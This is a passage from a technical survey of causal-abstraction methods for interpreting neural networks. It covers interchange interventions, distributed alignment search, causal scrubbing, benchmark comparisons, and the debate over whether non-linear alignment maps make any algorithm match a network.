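The network answers True when $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Take the base $p=0, q=1$ and the source $p=1, q=1$. Swapping in the source's value of $p$ should give True. But copying $h_1$ from the source gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still answers False. One might conclude that it doesn't represent $p$ separately.

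The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives $p$ as the first coordinate and $q$ as the second. Swapping the first coordinate and then reapplying the rotation gives $h_1 + h_2 = 1.88$, and the network outputs True, as it should. The hidden layer does encode the variable, but along a direction that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. Let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one in the activation space. The method changes the base activations $h_b$ to

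$$h^{*} = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_s$ are the source activations. This replaces the base's values along the $k$ directions with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone. It is the same as rotating the activations, swapping $k$ coordinates and rotating back. The network then finishes its run, and gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the output moves towards the algorithm's answer for that swap. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. With several variables, each gets its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others.

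Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the equality task perfectly, even for objects it had never seen. They then tested three algorithms, each of which also solves the task perfectly, so that behaviour alone couldn't tell them apart. These are the best scores over the sizes of layer and subspace that they tried:

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
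|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 99% | 65% | 50% |
| Identity of the first object | 52% | 55% | 52% |

The first layer supports the expected algorithm but not the one that stores the first object. By the third layer, the scores for the pair variables are at chance, presumably because the network has already merged them into its answer. The rotation made a large difference. For the two-variable algorithm, the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. These scores are limited in that they are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data used to train the rotation.

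Even a perfect score doesn't prove which variable a subspace encodes. If a subspace held the identities of both left-hand objects, a later layer could compare them, and swapping the subspace would have the same effect as swapping the left equality. Geiger and colleagues therefore trained a second rotation to find the identity of the first object within the equality subspace. It scored 51%, so the network seems to keep the relation and discard the objects' identities.

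The same check gave the opposite result in a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% IIA. But a second rotation split that subspace into the identities of the two words with up to 98% IIA, so the subspace stored the two words rather than the entailment relation between them. Without the second rotation, both networks would have seemed to match their algorithms equally well.

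They also ran DAS on untrained networks that solved the equality task no better than chance. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large enough random network contains some directions that happen to have the required effects.

### Scaling up to Alpaca

DAS still requires the researcher to guess how many directions a variable occupies. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) removed this step with Boundless DAS, which orders the rotated coordinates and gives each variable a block of them. The edges of the block start out blurred so that gradient descent can move them, then sharpen during training until each coordinate is either inside the block or outside it.

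Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights trained to follow instructions. They prompted Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for instance, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Four algorithms would solve the task, and they trained an alignment for each at seven layers and at every position from the price onwards.

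| Algorithm | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the price against the lower limit, then finish the comparison | 90% | about 50% |
| Check it against each limit, then combine the two results | 86% | about 50% |
| Compare its distance from the midpoint with half the range | 70% | about 60% |
| Store the range as a single variable and compare at the end | 72% | about 60% |

The first two algorithms are compatible, since the second only adds another variable. The last two beat a random rotation by just 10 to 12 points. IIA can exceed the model's accuracy because a swap sometimes puts a run that would have produced a wrong answer into a better state.

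Choosing the best of many layers and positions favours high scores, so the transfer tests matter more than the headline figures. An alignment trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 94% there and 95% on the range 2.51 to 5.51. The two-limit alignment still scored 83% when irrelevant text was added before the instruction, and also when the required answers were changed from yes and no to True and False. We would expect this of a variable that records the result of a comparison, since a direction that merely pushed the output towards "yes" should have failed when the answers changed.

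A comparison with a randomly initialised model of the same design supports this reading. At some positions, Boundless DAS reached 69% IIA on the random model, but always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. Wu and colleagues also found directions in the random model that made it output "dog" and "give". On every transfer test, the random model's score fell to zero. They conclude that a perfect score would identify a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction". A low score wouldn't rule out such a structure, since the network might encode a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or might use an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

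### Different algorithms for different inputs

Most real scores lie between chance and 100%, which makes them hard to interpret. If 70% of swaps succeed, the algorithm might be nearly right, or it might be a misleading description of a network that computes something else. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) suggest in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a network may follow different algorithms on different inputs.

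In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10, then looked in each layer for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total. Up to layer 4, they could find each number separately. At layer 11, only the total remained. In between, the scores changed gradually, and $X+Y$ scored highest of the three pairs. This makes sense because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at $Y$ it can use $X$ but not $Z$.

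The total $X+Y+Z$ scored 100% in every layer, but this hypothesis is empty because its only variable is the answer itself. The score shows that the subspace carries whatever determines the answer, but not how the model adds. Pîslar and colleagues use this hypothesis as a fallback. They choose a minimum IIA, assign as many inputs as possible to an informative algorithm that meets it, then as many of the remaining inputs as possible to another, and leave the rest to the empty one. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that the informative algorithms cover.

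They tested this on layer 7 of the addition model and on layer 10 of a second model, trained to evaluate short logical expressions. In one comparison from the logic task, single algorithms with 100% IIA covered at most half of the 64 inputs, while a combination of two covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When they lowered the required IIA to 80%, single algorithms covered every input, so combining them added no coverage.

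Some gain is guaranteed, because the procedure starts with the algorithm that covers the most inputs and can only add to it. It also sorts the inputs by which swaps succeeded and is scored on those same swaps. The result would be more convincing if a simple rule described the split, such as one algorithm for small numbers and another for large ones, and that rule also held for new inputs. Still, the method replaces an ambiguous 70% with a definite claim about which inputs an algorithm explains.

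### How causal scrubbing differs

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published with Redwood Research in 2022, is easily confused with interchange intervention because both copy activations between runs. An interchange intervention usually brings in a different value and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not hurt performance if the hypothesis is correct, then checks whether the network still performs as well as before.

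Suppose one subspace holds only whether the left pair matches, another holds only whether the right pair matches, and nothing else in the layer matters. To test this hypothesis on the base $(a,a,b,c)$, causal scrubbing fills the first subspace with its value from any input whose left pair matches, such as $(g,g,h,h)$, the second with its value from any input whose right pair doesn't match, and the rest of the layer with values from a random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer False. The score is the share of normal performance the network keeps over many such replacements.

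Causal scrubbing scrambles everything that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, so it can detect an influence that the researcher overlooked. IIA can miss such an influence because it leaves those parts of the base run unchanged. But causal scrubbing has difficulty refuting a hypothesis that permits few replacements. Suppose someone claims that the left subspace holds the exact identities of both objects. The only permitted replacements would then come from inputs that begin with the same two objects, so the claim would pass the test even if the network kept only whether they match. Testing the claim requires swapping the identity of only one object, as Geiger and colleagues did with their second rotation.

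The two methods fit into one theory. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use causal abstraction to describe causal scrubbing, patching, concept erasure and steering as different choices of algorithm and intervention.

### Comparing ways of finding a variable

Researchers can look for the part of a network that holds a variable using DAS, sparse autoencoders or plain neurons. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares these methods on the same models and input pairs. One task uses multiple-choice science questions, for which the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct choice in the list and then looks up the letter printed there.

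Suppose the base question labels its choices A, B, C and D, and the third is correct. The source question labels its choices Q, M, T and X, and the first is correct. If a researcher swaps in the source's position, the model should answer A, the base's first letter. If the researcher swaps in the source's letter, the model should answer Q. A method therefore can't pass both tests by finding a single subspace that controls the answer.

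The table gives IIA averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Every method except DAS starts from a fixed set of features and learns which of them to swap. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most.

| Method | Position, Gemma 2 2B | Letter, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Letter, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 74 (84) | 88 (99) |
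| Neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 69 (82) | 85 (100) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 72 (83) | 84 (100) |
| Autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 55 (67) | 74 (94) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS does best and that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. On these questions, the features were clearly worse than neurons. DAS leads on average, but in the best layer neurons matched or beat it for the letter. In two-digit addition, every method scored far lower for the carried digit, a variable that later work disputes. DAS also has a built-in advantage because it can use any directions that raise the score, while the other methods can only select from a fixed set.

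The "neurons" here are the individual numbers in the residual stream, so the result does not bear directly on the recent claims that MLP neurons are easy to interpret. It does count against the hope that autoencoders trained only to reconstruct activations would isolate the variables a model uses. The benchmark also leaves out every example the model got wrong, so the scores measure only how well an algorithm accounts for the model's correct answers.

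Later in 2025 the benchmark became a public competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the only team to enter the part on variables made significant gains, using low-dimensional and nonlinear maps in place of a rotation. There is a separate dispute over whether more flexible maps find more real structure or just make the test easier to pass.

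### Testing the measure itself

A benchmark that ranks methods by IIA relies on the assumption that IIA is a good measure. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested that assumption on systems whose correct explanations are known. They simulated ten systems, including a gas of individual particles, explained by the gas laws; transistor voltages, explained by logic gates; the 6502 processor found in early home computers; and a small transformer compiled from a known program. For each system, they also created invalid explanations by altering the system, the explanation or the map between them. They then checked whether each of more than thirty measures distinguished the valid explanations from the invalid ones.

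Only causal measures did so reliably. The other measures Méloux and colleagues tried, including probing accuracy, assessed predictive fit, shared information or similar responses to inputs. In a second set of tests, they planted six faults. No non-causal measure consistently caught all six, but this was nearly inevitable because they chose faults that either leave no trace in ordinary observations or appear only under particular interventions.

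More surprisingly, IIA detected only two of the six faults. Two of the four it missed can be found only by disturbing parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm but reverses its answer whenever one extra neuron is active, and no test input activates that neuron. Swaps within the two equality subspaces wouldn't activate it either, so IIA would be 100%. Other causal measures detected the remaining two faults without disturbing parts outside the explanation. IIA probably missed these two because it compares only final outputs, so an intermediate variable can be wrong without affecting the score.

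Méloux and colleagues propose a stricter measure, the causal abstraction error. They set one or more variables of the explanation to random values and set the corresponding parts of the system to any state that translates into those values. They then compare the variables of the two models, not only their final answers. They sometimes also add noise to the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation. The error is the average disagreement. This measure detected all six faults, and about 30 interventions were enough for most of the systems.

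The number of interventions needed to refute an invalid explanation depends mainly on how rarely it fails. For the compiled transformer, which ranks the items in a list, the invalid explanation failed only when the first item was the smallest. This happens in one of every $\ell$ lists of length $\ell$, and detecting the error with 95% reliability took roughly $2.5\,\ell$ interventions. The size of the transformer made little difference. An explanation that fails on one input in a thousand would therefore take thousands of interventions to refute.

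The new measure would be harder to apply to a language model. It needs a way to produce activations for any chosen value of a variable, which the team supplied by hand for their simulations, and a list of parts that ought to make no difference. An explanation of how Alpaca compares prices doesn't imply that the rest of its activations are irrelevant, since it needs many of them to write a sensible answer. The same team designed both the measure and the faults, so an independent set of faults would be a fairer test. IIA, the score that most of this literature reports, failed to detect four known faults, and that finding doesn't depend on the new measure.

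### How certain a score is

Papers usually report IIA as a single number from a limited sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate of an average over all the inputs and interventions that the claim is meant to cover, and attaches error bounds. If the number of swaps $n$ is fixed in advance, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured score is within

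$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one. With 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is 4.3 percentage points, so the intervals around scores of 90% and 86% would overlap. Narrowing it to one point takes about 18,400 swaps.

The formula no longer holds if the researcher watches the score and stops when it looks good, so Asiaee uses bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest bounds are wide, but a version that accounts for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs in several tests. One test compared a handwritten-digit classifier with a simplified copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The variance-based bounds took 64 runs to confirm that the two agreed at least 90% of the time under the chosen swaps, while the simplest bounds took 1,141. Researchers can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they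 give those results less weight in the average.

The same experiment shows how much a score depends on the choice of interventions. Each trial swapped a random selection of the 256 units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the simplified network agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, agreement fell to 69%. Quoting either figure without the swapping rule would be misleading. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several rules and notes that the bounds address only sampling error. They can't establish that a score measures the right thing, so a narrow interval around a high IIA doesn't rule out faults that IIA can't detect.

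## Whether too many algorithms match the same network

A high IIA means little if rival algorithms for the same task score just as high. The scores did separate the rivals in the equality task, but Geiger and colleagues had allowed only rotations as alignment maps, a restriction that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, without it, a network that solves a task matches practically any algorithm for that task, so even a perfect match is no longer evidence of how the network works.

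### How a map can do the algorithm's work

An alignment map $\phi$ re-encodes a layer's activations as a new list of equally many numbers. It has to be reversible, so that a researcher can swap some of the new numbers between two runs and turn the result back into activations:

$$h^{*} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_{Z},\; \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, and $Z$ marks the numbers that stand for the variable. In DAS, $\phi$ is a rotation, but the theorem allows it to be any reversible function of a layer.

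The proof is easiest to follow for one variable in one layer. We number the possible inputs and choose a $\phi$ under which each number in the new list is enough to identify the input. With a list of only two numbers, for example, input $i$ gets the code $(i, i)$, where the first number represents the variable and the second represents everything else. In an ordinary run, $\phi^{-1}$ turns $(i, i)$ back into the original activations, so the network gives its usual answer.

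Swapping the variable from source $s$ into base $b$ gives the code $(s, b)$, which no ordinary run produces. We can therefore let $\phi^{-1}$ send this code to any activation vector not already assigned to another code. Sutter and colleagues choose a vector that makes the network output the algorithm's answer for the swap. They can always work out that answer, because $s$ determines the variable's value and $b$ determines the rest.

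Let input 1 be $(a,a,b,c)$ and input 2 be $(d,e,f,f)$, where different letters stand for different objects. The last two columns give the answer that each of two algorithms requires.

| Code | Activation vector | Variable is "the left pair matches" | Variable is "the first object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | From input 1 | False | False |
| (2, 2) | From input 2 | False | False |
| (2, 1) | Free choice | True | True |
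| (1, 2) | Free choice | True | False |

The two algorithms differ only in the last row. To match one instead of the other, we map (1, 2) to a different vector and leave the network unchanged. The network's later layers only determine which vectors lead to True and which to False, so the map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

For an algorithm with several steps, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer. It leaves at least one number in each layer unswapped to carry forward the values of earlier variables.

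### The five assumptions

The theorem holds under five assumptions, which differ in how much they exclude.

1. It must be possible to number the inputs. This is true of text and digital images. It is false of the equality task as researchers usually set it up, with objects made of real numbers. The proof needs it so that the free vectors never run out. There are then countably many mixed codes, but uncountably many vectors that lead to each answer. On a computer both quantities are finite, though a layer of 512 16-bit numbers still has $2^{8192}$ possible states, far more than any test could use up.

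2. Different inputs must never produce identical activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove this for transformers with random weights, and the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues extends it to trained decoder-only models. Other networks can violate it, for instance by setting all negative numbers to zero, but the small networks in the experiments showed no collisions. For algorithms spread over several layers, the proof also needs the assumption to hold for activations that earlier swaps have altered, which a theorem about prompts doesn't cover.

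3. From every layer, some vector must lead to each possible answer. A language model may have a few words in its vocabulary that can never come first, though this seems rare in practice. For a test with two answers the assumption is almost automatic, since a network that solves the task already gives both.

4. The network must have room for the algorithm, with layers in the right order for its steps and a spare neuron in each. This does exclude some algorithms. A 12-layer network cannot match one that takes 50 consecutive steps. But most hypotheses that researchers test have one or two intermediate variables.

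5. The network must solve the task. The map leaves ordinary runs alone, so a wrong answer there would stay wrong. IIA hardly tests ordinary runs, however, because the source is nearly always a different input from the base. A network that fails the task might therefore still score well.

### Maps that researchers can actually train

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists, but it doesn't prove that anyone could find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks with up to ten layers. They scored the maps on swaps not used in training.

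In the equality task, rotations again scored much lower at the third layer than at the first. The non-linear maps scored close to 100% at all three layers for both the algorithm that checks each pair and the one that checks only the left pair. The earlier finding that the network has merged these variables by its third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. With the most complex map, small networks with random weights reached over 80% in the best of five attempts.

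But the algorithm that stores the first object still failed, staying near 50% with every map, although the theorem suggests that a good enough map should match it too. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their maps, since further experiments suggested that the network does encode the object's identity. In practice, then, even flexible maps distinguished this algorithm from the other two, but perhaps only because they weren't flexible enough.

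In their language-model experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million weights on indirect-object identification. In this task, a model completes a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second of the two names. It then outputs the other name.

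At every size, the non-linear map reached 100% IIA on the model with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to the fully trained 31M and 70M models, which never learn the task, though less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

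The test was repeated throughout the 410M model's training. The model began to master the task around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every step, including before training. A four-layer map did nearly as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and linear maps came close to 100% only once the model had finished training. Their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

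An eight-layer map therefore gives no evidence about this model, because it succeeds before the model has learned anything. The linear score is more informative because it rises as the model learns. Sutter and colleagues see this as a reason to favour linear encoding, but say they cannot support the intuition with an argument. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

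The resulting choice is called the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes in other ways, but if they allow any map, every algorithm matches the network. The debate over powerful probes involved the same choice. Many researchers had expected interventions to settle it, but interventions alone don't, because the researcher still chooses which part of the activations to intervene on.

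### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether these rivals arise only with exotic maps, using networks small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in both of the usual orders, by finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and by proposing an algorithm and then looking for it in the network.

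| Test | What passed |
|---|---|
| The circuit computes XOR without error when run on its own | 85 circuits |
| Each neuron in the circuit behaves like a logic gate on the data | 45,543 interpretations, about 536 per circuit |
| Swaps give the algorithm's answer every time (IIA of 100%) | 159 mappings, from only two algorithms |

One of the two algorithms checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. The other checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and accepts if either check succeeds. Both compute XOR, and both matched the network perfectly in several places. The mappings used ordinary groups of neurons, so restricting researchers to rotations would not exclude them.

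Not all of these explanations conflict in an important way. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two parts of the network as two incompatible explanations, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a redundant neuron or connection. They did remove trivial variants, such as those that swap the labels 0 and 1. But even a much lower count would include two different algorithms with perfect scores.

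They then varied the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Both searches left too many candidates. The causal test left far fewer than the search through circuits, although the two covered different kinds of explanation.

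A network with only four possible inputs gives researchers few ways to refute an explanation, so larger tasks might leave fewer explanations that fit. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly in those layers, and any working circuit for the whole network could end in any of them. This network is still far smaller than a language model. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might shrink at that scale, but they want anyone who thinks so to explain why.

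### Two inputs that always agree

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, gives an even simpler case. Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal in the data, and its output depends only on $x_1$. Another algorithm has a single input, which it passes through an intermediate variable to the output. Matching that input to $x_2$ passes the formal test, because interventions on the intermediate variable have the right effects and the model's two inputs never differ. But $x_2$ is the wrong cause. On the input $(0, 1)$, the algorithm would predict 1, while the model would output 0.

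The same difficulty arises with "The author that admires the teachers", where both "author" and "admires" indicate that the subject is singular. If every sentence in a test set has both cues and they always agree, a researcher cannot tell from swaps at a later layer which cue the network uses. The researcher can easily separate these two cues by writing "The author that admire the teachers" and checking whether the network predicts a singular or plural verb next. This is harder to do when nobody knows which two properties always occur together.

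In the comments, one reader proposed keeping such explanations but attaching a condition, here $x_1 = x_2$, because networks do learn shortcuts that work only on typical data. The post's author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation a good one. That seems right for anyone who wants to know what the network computes. With the condition attached, the explanation again only summarizes what the network does on familiar data, which is all that predictive fit requires.

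### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers met this problem decades earlier, when they asked what makes a physical object a computer. On a simple view, an object runs a program if we can map its physical states to the program's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on this view, almost everything runs every program. For example, a program might alternate between states A and B while a rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds. If we label the rock's first and third states A and its second and fourth states B, the rock runs the program. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that a wall would be running a word processor.

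David Chalmers replied that the mapping must preserve causal relations as well as the sequence of states. A program specifies what would happen from states that never occurred, which the labels on the rock don't do. Chalmers also required the program's state to have several components, each realised in its own part of the object, with the same causal relations between the parts as between the components. A rock is very unlikely to meet these conditions.

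Causal abstraction makes much the same demands in mathematical form. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that Sutter and colleagues have in effect produced a stronger triviality argument that holds even under Chalmers's conditions. It meets his requirement that each component occupy its own part of the system because an unrestricted alignment map can count any function of a whole layer as a "part".

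The new argument is also weaker than Putnam's because it assumes a network that already solves the task, so it doesn't apply to rocks. Facts about the network's behaviour are therefore unaffected. The argument casts doubt only on claims about which algorithm produces that behaviour, which are the claims interpretability researchers want to make.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example in which the re-encoding is quite modest. Suppose a circuit for the equality task stores two values. $D_1$ is whether the left pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, which the circuit computes from all four objects in a single step. It never separately works out whether the right pair matches. But define

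$$B_2 = (D_1 = D_2)$$

If $D_1$ is True and the answer is False, the right pair cannot match, and $B_2$ is False. $B_2$ also equals the missing value in the other three cases, so re-encoding $(D_1, D_2)$ as $(D_1, B_2)$ turns the circuit into the expected algorithm. To change only the left equality, a researcher would have to fix $D_1$ and also rewrite the rule for $D_2$.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that the circuit implements that algorithm if the aim is only to explain one fixed behaviour, though many people would disagree. Their reason is that the match specifies which changes to the circuit would produce which results, as an explanation should on a widely held view of causal explanation. They even suggest reading the theorem positively, as a guarantee that one can always control a successful network through the variables of a suitable algorithm. This is hard to accept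 for the lookup table in the proof, which offers control without any insight into the network because one must already know the algorithm's answer for every swap to build it. When the aim is to predict behaviour in new cases, however, they agree that some maps are better than others.

### Allowing only linear maps

Most researchers already avoid the theorem by using rotations. A lookup table needs a separate choice for every ordered pair of base and source inputs, and a thousand inputs form 999,000 such pairs. A rotation of a 512-number layer has 130,816 parameters however many inputs there are, so one that gets nearly all of those pairs right must rely on some regularity in the activations. This protection is weaker in very wide layers with few test inputs, which fits the finding that DAS can beat chance on large random networks.

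Linear maps also have the same rationale as linear probes, which is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs. Neuroscientists often use linear maps for similar reasons.

The drawback is that a network may encode a variable in some other way. The clearest case comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. It is as if an "a" in first place added 10 along some line and an "a" in second place added 1, so that 11 meant an "a" in both places. Swapping the value along that line changes both positions together, and no rotation can separate them.

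Evidence from language models is less decisive. Some models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. No single direction captures these shapes, but a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a non-linearly encoded causal variable. But nearly all the searches had used linear methods, so the lack of examples is only limited evidence against non-linear encoding.

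*Parasite Features*, from November 2026, cites a growing list of papers, several from that year, as evidence of more complex codes. In its experiments, rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that required more flexible maps, but more flexible maps raised the risk of false matches. Linear maps can also produce false matches, so although the general theorem doesn't apply when maps are restricted to linear ones, not every linear match is trustworthy.

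### Charging for complexity

A less rigid policy would accept non-linear maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers could report the simplest map that reaches a given IIA, or plot IIA against complexity, as others have done for probes. Under this policy, the match with Pythia-410M improves during training, because matching the model with random weights takes a map with several layers, while a nearly linear map is enough for the trained model.

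Geiger, Harding and Icard give a reason beyond taste for preferring simplicity. Learning in both people and neural networks tends to favour compact solutions, so a short algorithm with a simple map may be closer to what training produced. This is only a tendency, so a particular network could still have learned a clumsy solution.

The difficulty is deciding how much to penalize complexity. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and recommend deciding case by case. If one algorithm reaches 95% with a rotation and another reaches 99% with a two-layer map, the theory of causal abstraction gives no way to tell which describes the network better. The penalty would also count against a non-linear map when the network does use a non-linear code. Choosing the sparsest explanation doesn't always leave only one, as Méloux and colleagues found with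 the XOR networks. They also ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different account.

Comparing the network with an untrained copy avoids part of this problem. A map of the same kind, trained in the same way, should do much worse on the copy's random weights. This check doesn't require a general rule for weighing a map's complexity against its accuracy. The eight-layer map fails it. When two algorithms both pass, the check can't be used to choose between them.

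### Demanding success on new inputs

A lookup table is useless for inputs it doesn't contain. Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with trained maps. When the training and test sentences for the indirect-object task had no names in common, IIA on the test sentences was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for their order.

Geiger, Harding and Icard consider this the most promising answer. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, the same procedure should work for a pair of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. A claim about the algorithm is therefore a prediction about new cases. They cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether a language model would answer correctly when a task was changed, such as by giving prices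 in Turkish lira instead of dollars. The transfer tests on Alpaca, where the random model's scores fell to zero, rely on the same idea.

The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that distinguishes the candidate algorithms. The non-linear maps in the main experiments also worked on held-out examples, so an ordinary test set doesn't rule them out. In the puzzle of the two equal inputs, only examples with $x_1 \neq x_2$ would help, however many more we collected with $x_1 = x_2$. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that causal inference can specify which maps from activations to high-level structure are valid, and what data or assumptions they need.

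This answer also has a drawback, because requiring broad generalisation would reject a correct description of a narrow mechanism. When a map fails on new names, it may have overfitted, or the network may handle those names differently. A researcher can reduce the ambiguity by checking whether the network still performs the task on the new inputs. If it does and the map fails, the map is at least not a full account of how the network does the task. If both fail, the map may still have been right about the original inputs.

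### Accepting a family of explanations

An explanation of a network may not need to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues mention this precedent and suggest that for some purposes an explanation need only predict behaviour and allow people to control it. But two algorithms that agree on every tested swap may disagree elsewhere, as in the puzzle, so accepting both requires a way to tell harmless differences from harmful ones.

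Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test whether two models share an algorithm without having to specify it, they create variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the task. They then check whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model, using a similarity measure that allows for linear transformations. The score is 1 if neither resemblance tends to be stronger, and 0 if a model always resembles its own variants more.

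The calibration used transformers with known algorithms, built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that mixed sorting with counting averaged 0.01. On indirect-object identification, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models, though a few cross-family pairs scored higher than expected.

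A family of explanations is less useful than a single algorithm for understanding what a model is doing, but it can still save researchers some work, since an analysis of Pythia-160M might also apply to Pythia-2.8B. The method still has some of the earlier problems, because its similarity measure is linear and it uses a circuit to choose which components to alter, when that circuit may be one of many that work.

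In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove exactly which re-encodings of a network's representation are harmless. Suppose each variable of an algorithm has its own block of numbers in the representation. One can re-encode the numbers within a block in any reversible way, and move numbers to new positions, without disturbing any abstraction built on those blocks, as long as one keeps track of which numbers belong to which variable. Any other re-encoding breaks at least one such abstraction, although it may leave others intact.

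Their example of a harmful change replaces two binary variables $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(y_1, y_2)$, where $y_2 = x_2$ and $y_1$ is 1 exactly when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. Setting $x_1$ to 0 now means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$ instead of fixing one variable at a constant. The re-encoding in Geiger, Harding and Icard's circuit mixes two variables in the same way, which helps explain why people hesitate to say the circuit implements the algorithm.

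The result also suggests that linearity may be the wrong criterion for deciding which maps to allow, since a linear map that mixes blocks may not be harmless, even though a non-linear code within a block is. The map in Sutter and colleagues' proof mixes blocks as much as possible, because each number in its code is enough to identify the entire input.

Zaghw and colleagues tested this on small autoencoders trained independently on the same synthetic data. They translated edits of a whole block from one model into four others, and the errors in the edited outputs were only slightly larger than the models' ordinary reconstruction errors. They had trained ten such models and discarded six that reconstructed the data poorly. Both the theorem and the experiment require known blocks, or labelled examples for matching the blocks to concepts. Rival algorithms for a real network usually divide a layer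 into different blocks, and the theorem doesn't determine which division is right.

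## False matches found by linear maps

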